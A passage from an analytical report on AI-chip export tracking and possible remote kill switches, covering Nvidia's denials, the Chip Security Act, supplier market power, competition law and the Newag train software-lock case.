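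Nvidia published its "no kill switches" statement within days of the summons. It denied that its chips had backdoors and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The Clipper chip scrambled telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies. Police with legal authority could have the halves combined to listen in.

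In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the safeguard meant to keep this access working. The chip checked it with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try forged values until one passed. The user could then encrypt a call without leaving the police a usable way in. Blaze's attack defeated the government's access but did not let outsiders eavesdrop, so it is weaker evidence than Nvidia implies that backdoors help hackers. It is better evidence that a government's control can inconvenience honest buyers without stopping determined ones.

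The Action Fund gives three replies to the Clipper comparison. Location checks could come in a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware. The checks would not read a customer's data. Companies would also run them openly, whereas Clipper used secret algorithms. These are good answers about tracking, but only the one about data would still hold for an off switch. Even if a manufacturer delivered the switch by firmware update and ran it openly, the customer would still depend on whoever held the key.

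### What the suspicion did to sales in China

Nvidia's H20 sales in China collapsed in 2025, but much of the fall happened before the summons. In the quarter that ended in late July, Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China, entirely because US controls had blocked the sales.

The next quarter's sales are a better guide to the accusation's effect. In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s by the end of October if political problems eased. It shipped about $50 million. The shortfall is roughly the most the accusation could have cost Nvidia in those three months, and the true figure is probably much lower, because the US government had only just started to grant licences and wanted 15% of the revenue. Kress blamed geopolitics and stronger competition within China.

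Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had also urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the same regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, after officials had concluded that domestic processors were about as good as the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed. A government worried only about a hidden switch would not have needed to make that comparison. The pressure on companies looks more like industrial policy, for which security was one reason and the most convenient to give in public.

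It is also hard to tell from later sales how much the suspicion reduced demand. At the end of 2025, the US government approved sales of the more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. By November 2026, according to Maggie Eastland, who covers chip policy for Bloomberg, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. But it was then under intense scrutiny in Washington over smuggling, so the halt is weak evidence of what Chinese buyers feared. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, so some customers there clearly did not think the risk of a hidden switch ruled out every Nvidia product.

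The accusation that Nvidia's chips contain a remote off switch probably reduced purchases, mainly because officials acted on it, but nobody can reliably measure its separate effect. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, describes Jensen Huang's argument against US export controls, which is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. Beijing can create the same protected market by telling companies not to buy from Nvidia, and a suspected switch gives it a reason that Nvidia cannot easily disprove.

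### The optional software of December 2025

Four months after denying that its chips contained spyware, Nvidia introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that could show where the chips were. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, customers install the monitoring program, or agent, themselves and can then see each chip's location, workload, temperature and power use through Nvidia's cloud. This was consistent with Nvidia's August statement, which had defended monitoring that users knew about and agreed to.

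Because Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, customers can see what it collects and check that it only reads data. According to Converge Digest, the agent's components include Nvidia's existing tool for monitoring data-centre chips and its attestation software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the service works with three generations of chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but it offers less proof that their data come from a genuine chip.

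The agent can also reveal a good deal about a customer's business, because it records how hard the chips are working, how much power they draw and how busy the links between them are. The Action Fund argues that a rough location is harmless compared with power patterns, which could reveal when a company is training AI. That is a fair reply to someone who worries only about location, but the power data should worry a customer who competes with Nvidia or with one of its favoured partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports, however, that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses the software.

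Since installation was voluntary, Jacobs expected the software to do little against smuggling. A smuggler could simply decline to install it.

### The bill changes in committee

On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The same article reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but had privately responded to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not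 confirm this.

Other trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before the law required it. The Action Fund replied that nobody could obtain such proof without deploying the technology. It added that prototypes already ran on H100s and that Nvidia itself had called software-based verification technically feasible. The associations had a better point about "air-gapped" data centres, which have no outside network connection and so cannot respond to a server's requests. By the time the committee voted, the bill's sponsors had met this objection by accepting other methods.

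The fullest recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, the Republican sponsor in the House, offered on 28 June as an addition to the annual defence act. It would require every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether someone had illegally diverted it. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. It could be any of these:

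- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another company that Commerce trusts, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- location checks that measure signal delay to a trusted server;
- some other method that Commerce finds reliable.

Inspections avoid the network problem but have their own weaknesses. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" visits are not surprise visits, so an owner could prepare for them. In a case brought in March 2026, prosecutors alleged that the accused had used replica servers to fool inspectors. The accused allegedly diverted about $510 million of equipment to China over a few weeks in 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste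 Asiático* (2026).

Commerce would have wide discretion under Huizenga's text. It would choose the mechanisms and report on them to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. It could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, based on national security, foreign policy and the risk of smuggling. For example, one company might get an annual inspection while its rival had to answer location checks every hour. The "destinations of concern" would be countries under a US arms embargo and any other country the Secretary added. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much, among other conditions, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

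The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version of the bill would take only ten more staff and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. With so few people, Commerce would depend heavily on what exporters told it.

The Action Fund's defence fits the text least well on privacy. It argues that location data would stay with companies unless they had a diversion or tampering to report. But Huizenga's text allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to require anyone involved in designing, selling or transferring the chips to supply the information. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. If officials ever gained the power to disable chips remotely, they could also use the record to target particular users.

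### What the text says about disabling chips

The sponsors softened the provisions on disabling chips in Huizenga's version. It omits Cotton's clause about modifying the functionality of smuggled chips and the aim of serving any foreign policy objective the Secretary considers appropriate. Commerce "may" require improved mechanisms after further study, where Cotton's version had "shall". The study still covers "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which is broad enough to include disabling.

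Huizenga's text also says that nothing in the act may be construed to "direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working or behave differently when it left an approved area. A similar rule covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so an administration could not use them against an American laboratory's domestic data centre.

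The kill-switch clause is weaker than an explicit ban, although the Action Fund reads it as one. A law that does not direct an official to do something does not necessarily forbid it, and the same list of rules preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process". Huizenga's text has no such condition, although one would be useful.

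Owners would also have limited recourse against Commerce. The text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, including its provisions on judicial review. A foreign company could still bring a constitutional claim, but if it objected to stricter tracking than its rival faced, it would find it hard to get a judge to examine the department's reasons. The limited recourse matters less while the worst result is an extra inspection. If Commerce required a remote off switch under the same provisions, the owner might have no ordinary way to contest its use.

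### Nvidia's order and the agreement in Congress

Nvidia's software was optional at first, but in early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, and Tom's Hardware observed that Nvidia could use those benefits as leverage. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it was extending the requirement to all specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. It did not give a timetable or say how it would verify locations.

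Martin interviewed an executive of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia. The executive worried that new US rules were "vilifying an entire region" and delaying honest customers, but said he would readily install the software if it helped get chips approved. Such incentives make a condition of supply hard to refuse even when no law requires it.

Nvidia's order also weakens its trade association's claim that tracking may not be feasible. Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is still a modest test. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, which is more than the service now covers.

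Congress was meanwhile moving to require some form of monitoring. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defence act included the Chip Security Act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the final package. Eastland's sources told her that the bill had changed little and that Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 5 December, there was no report that Congress had released the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed the defence act every year for more than half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but its final terms may differ from Huizenga's June text.

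If the president signs the act this month and the June deadlines remain unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the basic mechanisms. It would finish its first study of stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could require them by the end of 2030.

### What would turn tracking into a switch

Critics are right that tracking and remote disablement share many parts. Both need a chip that can prove its identity, a channel to a server, and records of who owns the chip and where it is allowed to be, so a company that has built a reliable tracking system has already built much of what a remote off switch requires.

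Turning tracking into a remote off switch would require adding something that makes the chip stop, and the obvious way is firmware that requires an operating licence. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent could not impose that requirement because it runs on the owner's server, where the owner can inspect it, block its connection or delete it.

Only the chip's designer, which controls the signing key, could readily add such firmware, so Commerce would need Nvidia's cooperation or a way to compel it. Petrie's estimates suggest that a basic version would not be very hard to engineer. The owners of existing chips would also have to install the new firmware, but Nvidia could press them to do so, as it now does with Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia publishes the source code of the agent but not of its firmware, so outsiders would find it harder to check whether a firmware update contained a switch.

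US law would probably not prevent this. Under the June text, the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require a switch, and an official who tried to use it to require one would face a strong argument that Congress had meant to leave that out. But the official might be able to use older powers. Commerce can attach conditions to export licences, and could plausibly require firmware that disables smuggled chips as a condition of a large sale. The rule about kill switches also does not apply to chipmakers, so Huizenga's text would not forbid Nvidia from building a switch for its own reasons, though a secret one might break its contracts or the buyer's national law.

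The argument's weakest assumption is that someone will want to go from tracking chips to disabling them. Congress has moved away from disabling chips since May 2025, and Nvidia has firmly rejected the idea. A confirmed kill switch would hurt Nvidia by proving Beijing right and alarming customers everywhere else. But Nvidia went from offering tracking as an optional service to imposing it on foreign cloud companies in less than a year, under political pressure and before Congress had passed any law. A serious incident involving smuggled chips could put Nvidia under similar pressure to abandon its promise not to build kill switches.

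Tracking can also give its operator leverage, even if the operator cannot switch the chips off. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to lead Commerce to deny more export licences. If a cloud company refuses to enrol, Nvidia can withhold partner status, which brings preferred access to the next generation of chips. The cloud company's existing chips would keep running, but it would have to compete with rivals that got the new ones first.

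## Nvidia's licences and market share: how a dominant supplier could hurt rivals

Nvidia can demand more from a cloud company that cannot easily buy its next chips elsewhere. A supplier is dominant when it has enough market power that its customers cannot easily switch to another. Nvidia fits that description, although estimates of its market share range from about 60% to about 90%.

### Two ways of counting Nvidia's share

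The research group Epoch AI estimates how much AI computing power the major chipmakers ship each quarter. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* gives its figures for April to June 2026:

| Chipmaker | Share of computing power shipped | How customers usually get the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | Buy them, or rent them from a cloud company |
| Google | 25.4% | Rent them from Google |
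| Amazon | 4.6% | Rent them from Amazon |
| AMD | 4.1% | Buy them, or rent them from a cloud company |
| Huawei | 3.2% | Buy or rent them, mostly in China |

Nvidia's share has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025, though the numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the group converts each chip into a number of H100s by comparing rated peak speeds, and that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The group is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

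Other estimates are much higher. The *New York Times* has put Nvidia's share of the chips in big AI projects at about 90%, and *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the same figure for the whole market. The estimates may differ mainly because they count different things. Google and Amazon have mostly used their own chips or rented them out, so a company that wanted to own its hardware had to choose among the other suppliers. Without Google and Amazon, Epoch's figures give Nvidia 62.5 / (62.5 + 4.1 + 3.2), or just under 90%.

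That gap may narrow, because Google has begun selling chips to outside customers. Amazon's chief executive said in July that its chip operation would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. But Nvidia is still far larger, and its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. AMD's took in $8.5 billion in roughly the same period.

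China is the exception. Analysts expect domestic chips, led by Huawei's and Cambricon's, to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Nvidia has little commercial leverage over a Chinese laboratory that has moved to Huawei's chips.

### Why switching is slow

Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. AMD offers an alternative called ROCm and a tool that translates some CUDA code, but acknowledges that the two systems' tools "are not directly interchangeable". Amazon says that programs written with PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, run on its Trainium chips without modification. So a company that uses standard tools can switch to other chips more easily than one that has spent years tuning its own CUDA code. But Anna Wu of the investment research firm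 Floodlines Research considers switching slow and costly, and says Google's chips cannot replace Nvidia's for every job.

A customer that changes supplier also has to change its networking equipment, because suppliers link their chips into different systems. AMD links 72 chips in one system, and Google links 9,216. The customer also has to wait for delivery. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals, so a shortage at TSMC can affect several chipmakers at once.

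Shares in AMD and in Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, rose when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Investors were betting that competitors would gain business from the upheaval. But any such shift would take a long time to make much difference to a customer with 100,000 Nvidia chips already installed.

### What Nvidia already restricts

Nvidia already sells something close to an operating licence for data-centre chips. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one server, share a chip. Nvidia says that in version 16, a virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes. The software then limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA. After 24 hours, it limits graphics to three frames a second and stops CUDA, which makes the virtual machine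 useless for most AI work. The restrictions end once the machine gets a licence, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

This is ordinary product pricing. The customer buys an extra program whose terms are public, and can run AI work directly on the same chip without it. But it shows that a timed slowdown already works commercially on data-centre chips.

Nvidia went further in February 2021, when it announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 gaming card would recognise the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halve the card's mining speed. (A driver is the program through which a computer operates a device.) Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, who were struggling to find any, and it also launched a separate line of processors for miners. The following month it accidentally released a driver without this limit, which let some owners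 mine at full speed.

The limiter went beyond pricing because it restricted what an owner could do with a working card. But Nvidia announced it before the RTX 3060 went on sale, and that May extended it only to newly made cards of other models, so buyers knew what they were getting. If Nvidia had slowed cards that miners already owned, it would have taken away something they had paid for.

Nvidia's ban on using gaming cards in data centres affected people who already owned them. The Register (2018) reported that Nvidia had just added a clause headed "No Datacenter Deployment" to the driver licence for its GeForce and Titan cards, with an exception for blockchain processing. The clause covered the software, but a card is of little use without a driver. An owner who had already filled a server room with these cards could either keep an old driver or install a new one and break its terms.

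Nvidia said it had not built the cards for data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers buy the similar but more expensive Tesla line. Both explanations could be true, though the exception for blockchain is hard to reconcile with a worry about heat or reliability, since miners run their cards hard and around the clock. The clause restricts what an owner may do and probably also protects a price difference, but it is only a contract term and does not make a card stop working.

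Nvidia's current driver licence keeps the data-centre ban and also forbids users to bypass any technical limitation in the software. Another GeForce licence has a more worrying term, "Defensive Suspension", which lets Nvidia suspend or end a customer's rights to the software "in its sole discretion" if the customer starts or joins any legal proceeding against the company. There is no sign that Nvidia has used this term against a customer who complained about a restriction, and the licence covers gaming products. But if a licence for data-centre firmware had the same term, a supplier could respond to a lawsuit over disabled chips by disabling more of them.

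### Punishing customers who buy from rivals

A supplier that could disable chips remotely might use that power to keep customers from leaving. Nvidia would have a financial motive to do this. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, is about 75%, which Huxiu puts some 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. Nvidia therefore loses a lot of profit when a large order goes to AMD, and the customer may not come back once its engineers have learned to use ROCm, AMD's software for programming its chips.

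Regulators have already asked about a milder version of this. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026, US Justice Department officials have explored whether Nvidia pressured customers and whether it unfairly offered more AI chips to those who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. These are investigators' questions, as described by two unnamed people, not findings.

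Nvidia could hurt a customer more easily by rationing new chips than by disabling old ones, since rationing needs no special hardware and Nvidia could blame a shortage. But rationing works poorly against a customer that has decided to stop buying from Nvidia altogether, while a remote off switch would still work on the chips that customer already has.

Nvidia's largest customers are fairly safe. Big cloud companies provided $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its latest quarterly data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that they own most of the world's AI computing power. Several of them also design their own chips. If Nvidia slowed the processors it had sold to Amazon, Amazon could cut its next order and build more of its own Trainium chips. The companies that do most to help Nvidia's rivals are therefore the hardest for Nvidia to punish.

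Smaller cloud companies are more exposed. Under some agreements, Nvidia has promised to buy any computing capacity they fail to sell to others, and may take a share of the revenue from it. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that financing arrangements which help such companies buy Nvidia's chips could lead to an antitrust suit against it. These arrangements may benefit both sides, but a company that depends on Nvidia for hardware and credit would hesitate to accuse it of wrongdoing.

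### A threat against 100,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia can disable its chips remotely, and a cloud company that rents out 100,000 of them plans to buy its next 20,000 chips from AMD. Nvidia hints that the company's licence renewals may become slow unless it cancels the AMD order.

Rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, so $3 an hour is an assumption here. It is plausible given what chips cost. Huxiu puts a high-end Nvidia chip at about $30,000, which comes to 86 cents an hour over four years of constant use, and the rent also has to pay for servers, buildings, electricity and profit. At $3, the owner would lose

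100,000 × 24 × $3 = $7.2 million a day,

or $216 million in 30 days. Each dollar on or off the hourly price changes the daily loss by $2.4 million.

Now suppose that each AMD chp would save the company $5,000, so cancelling the order would cost it $100 million. By the earlier rule, it should give in if the probability of a shutdown times the loss exceeds $100 million. For a 30-day stop, the probability would have to be above 46%, so a vague hint might not be enough. If the company thought the chance was only one in ten, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion, or about four and a half months of rent. But the company could lose more than that rent, because a big tenant whose training run stopped might leave for good, and the company would still have to pay its lenders.

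An order for 20,000 chips at $30,000 each with a 75% margin would bring Nvidia $450 million in gross profit. Nvidia could also win the order honestly by matching AMD's price and still make $350 million, so the threat is worth only $100 million more than fair competition. If the threat became public and other customers moved 1% of one quarter's data-centre orders elsewhere, Nvidia would lose about $800 million in gross profit. On these figures, the threat would on average earn less than fair competition if the chance of exposure is higher than about one in eight, even before any fine.

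This result is fairly reassuring, but it is based on treating the order as a single sale. A supplier that feared AMD was about to become a serious alternative for everybody would value stopping AMD much more.

### Favouring AI developers in which the supplier has a stake

Nvidia has also invested in companies that use its chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its stakes in other businesses were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Nvidia has guaranteed leases for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI is due to occupy, with its total liability capped at $105 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse certain losses, but Nvidia warned investors that it might not recover them in full.

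A supplier in this position gains if the developer it favours releases a better model first. It could renew a rival developer's licences late or slow some of that developer's chips, and blame a technical fault.

The main deterrent is that the competitor is also Nvidia's customer. If a developer responded by taking $1 billion of orders elsewhere, Nvidia would lose about $750 million in gross profit. If Nvidia held, say, a 5% stake in the favoured developer, that company would have to become $15 billion more valuable for Nvidia to break even. If Nvidia had invested in both developers, it would also damage its own investment in the competitor. These losses would deter Nvidia much less if the target were a small laboratory that buys few chips and has no investment from Nvidia.

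Google may have a stronger motive than Nvidia, because it makes AI models itself. Its Gemini competes with Claude, made by Anthropic, which leases Google's chips. Google could cut Anthropic off by suspending its cloud account. But Google would then lose a large customer and hurt Broadcom, its partner in designing the chips, which has guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal to finance Anthropic's lease. Anthropic also spreads its work over four kinds of chip, which is probably the best defence a customer has. There is no evidence that Google has threatened to cut Anthropic off.

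### Closing the second-hand market

Each sale of a used H100 may replace the sale of a new chip. A supplier that issued operating licences could reduce this competition by refusing to transfer them or by charging the second owner a fee. It could say it was guarding against smuggling, and sometimes that would be true, since resale is one way that chips reach forbidden buyers.

Nvidia's driver licence already forbids users from selling or transferring the software. This does little to prevent the resale of cards today, because a card's next owner can download the driver and accept the terms. With an operating licence, the new owner would need the supplier's approval.

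US patent law would do little to help the supplier control its chips after selling them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark, a printer maker, had sold toner cartridges at a discount on condition that buyers did not reuse or resell them. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights ended with the sale, so it could not use them against a company that refilled the cartridges. But the ruling left contract claims open and did not require manufacturers to make a resold device work, so a supplier could still use a firmware lock to disable resold chips.

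The effect on financing is probably a stronger deterrent. Buyers pay more for equipment they can resell, and lenders can recover money from a bankrupt cloud company by selling its chips. If the supplier could make those chips worthless to the next owner, lenders would want higher interest or a guarantee. Nvidia has said it would cover up to 25% of a deal to finance AI chips, so it could bear some of the loss if resale values fell.

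### Rules that smaller chipmakers cannot meet

A dominant company can also gain from a law that requires every AI chip to have a remote off switch, if it can afford to develop the switch and its competitors can't. Developing secure firmware and running licence servers costs about the same for a thousand chips as for a million. Suppose that cost is $50 million. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about an hour, while a start-up might need a whole funding round to raise it. According to Huxiu, about 150 companies are developing AI chips, and many are start-ups.

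Nvidia has so far opposed requirements to build remote controls into its chips. In its August 2026 quarterly report, it warned that the US government might require tracking and throttling mechanisms that could disable or impair its chips, and that such mandates could create vulnerabilities, expose it to liability and reduce demand. It also complained that export controls affect it more than some competitors. A rule that applied only to the fastest exported chips would exempt many start-ups and burden Nvidia most.

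Nvidia's interests could change if Congress seemed certain to pass such a rule. Nvidia would then want the technical standard to match what it had already built, such as Fleet Intelligence, and competitors might have to license its technology or start again. This is the least likely of the four abuses at the moment, given Nvidia's public opposition. It is also the only one that would normally be legal in the United States, where courts protect companies that petition the government even if they aim to harm competitors.

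### How competition law treats a refusal

American and European law both allow a company to become dominant by selling better products. They differ on when a company counts as dominant and on what duties it then has to its customers.

In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. Courts now look at more than market share, but Nvidia's 62.5% falls in his doubtful range and the 90% estimate meets his test. A case could therefore depend on whether the judge thought the chips Google rents out compete with the chips Nvidia sells.

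Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Since 1991, the EU's Court of Justice has presumed that a company with a lasting market share of 50% or more is dominant, barring exceptional circumstances. Nvidia would probably meet that test.

American law usually lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Trinko* (2004), leaving only a narrow exception for cases such as ending a profitable arrangement to harm a competitor. But the Court has been stricter with companies that punish customers for dealing with a rival. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), it ruled that a dominant Ohio newspaper had attempted to monopolise by refusing advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. A supplier that disabled its chips when customers also bought from AMD would be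 doing much the same thing, and to equipment those customers already owned.

In *United Brands* (1978), a dominant banana supplier stopped selling to a Danish distributor after the distributor took part in a rival brand's advertising campaign. The European Court of Justice held that a dominant company may not cut off a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. A new customer has much weaker rights. Under *Bronner* (1998), it generally has to show that it cannot compete without the product and that the refusal would eliminate competition.

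Tying means selling one product on condition that the customer also takes another. A supplier would be doing this if it renewed operating licences only for customers who bought its networking equipment. American courts may condemn tying when the seller has market power in the first product, although in the *Microsoft* case of 2001 an appeals court insisted on weighing the benefits of combining software products against the harm. Article 102 lists tying as a form of abuse, along with treating equivalent customers unequally in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. The second category would cover a supplier that renewed licences faster for developers it had invested in. US law has no equally broad rule against unequal treatment.

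The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking competition law. For Nvidia, that would be about $46 billion if its revenue stayed at the latest quarter's level for a year. In the United States, a customer who wins an antitrust suit can recover three times its loss. But the customer has to prove why its chips stopped, using records that the supplier controls, and a full case can last for years. A judge could order the supplier to keep the chips running in the meantime if the customer acted quickly and had good evidence. The competition case closest to a hidden off switch is a Polish one about trains.

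### The investigations into Nvidia

No competition authority is known to have made a final finding that Nvidia abused its market power, and none of the reported investigations is about disabling hardware remotely. The US inquiry began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's sales practices and acquisitions, including its planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Officials have asked whether owning Hugging Face would let Nvidia harm rivals. Nvidia says the platform would keep working with a range of chipmakers.

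The Justice Department is also reviewing whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion arrangement with Groq to limit antitrust scrutiny, according to a Bloomberg report described in International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%*. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive but did not formally buy the company. In November, Semafor reported that an antitrust investigation was focused specifically on Nvidia. The department has not sued, and NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* reports that Semafor found no sign of plans for criminal charges and did not explain what the investigation covered.

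France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The following month, Nvidia told investors that the authority was questioning whether gaming chips and data-centre chips were separate products. If they are not, Nvidia will find it harder to argue that the licence clause keeping gaming cards out of data centres is a technical precaution. Regulators in the EU, Britain, China and South Korea have also asked Nvidia for information, including how it divides scarce chips among its customers.

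China's market regulator has gone furthest, publishing a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia says the regulator objected to its selling Chinese customers weaker products than it sold elsewhere, which US export controls required. Although the finding is not final and came during a trade dispute, it shows the difficulty a chipmaker would face if Washington ordered it to disable chips in another country, because obeying could break that country's competition law.

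## Newag's trains: software locks that shut out rival repair shops

In 2022, trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag began failing to start after independent workshops had serviced them. Security researchers later reported that code in the trains' control computers had stopped them, in some cases because they had spent too long at a competitor's site. Newag denies putting the code there, and no court has decided who did. The workshops had to work out whether the trains were broken or somebody had locked them, and the owner of a stopped AI chip would face the same problem.

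### Overhauled trains that would not start

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, had eleven Newag Impuls electric trains due for an overhaul at one million kilometres. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, some $750,000 below Newag's. Its mechanics took the first train apart, sent the parts to their makers for checks and rebuilt it using Newag's manual of about 20,000 pages. The on-board computer then showed the train as ready to run, but the inverters supplied no voltage to the motors.

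The same thing happened to the next train. A workshop in Szczecin, at the other end of the country, had similar trouble with another Impuls. A working train also failed when SPS coupled it to a stranded one to tow it away, and by December 2023 the researchers had still not explained why. With its six longest trains out of service, the operator had to cut its timetable. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual mentioned no such system.

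Each idle train cost SPS more than $1,000 a day in penalties. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case* reports that SPS faced a penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €500,000), and that the operator sent trains back to Newag, which got them running for an additional payment. So Newag, which had lost the tender, was earning money from the failures, whatever their cause.

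Somebody at SPS then searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning hacking competitions. Three of its members, Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, took the job.

### The conditions in the control software

The researchers found several conditions that would stop a train. One was a stay of at least ten days at a workshop, which the software detected by comparing the train's satellite position with stored coordinates of workshops around Poland. One pair of coordinate ranges published by BadCyber marks out a strip about 550 metres long and 40 metres wide beside the main station in Bydgoszcz, on the site of PESA, another Polish train manufacturer. The list also included one of Newag's own workshops, but the lock worked there only if someone had switched on an extra setting, presumably for testing.

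Some trains locked after standing still for too long, wherever they were. Woźniak's *Newag admits* gives the limit as 21 days. Another lock stopped a train when a mechanic replaced a particular component, which the software recognised by its serial number. One train was programmed to fail after a million kilometres, when its overhaul was due.

One lock made a train report a broken compressor if the day was 21 or later, the month was November or later, and the year was 2021 or later. An independent workshop was due to service the train in November 2021, but it went in early and returned to work in January 2022, when the month no longer met the condition. It failed on 21 November 2022, but mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. Because the software tested the day and month separately, the train worked again on 1 December, when the day was too low, and failed again from 21 December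 until the new year. Woźniak identifies the train as 31WE-015 and writes that this happens every year.

Almost every train had a different software version and set of functions, so the same lock did not appear on every train. The researchers examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions of this kind in 24. Operators had brought in trains that had already broken down, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many Newag trains had locks.

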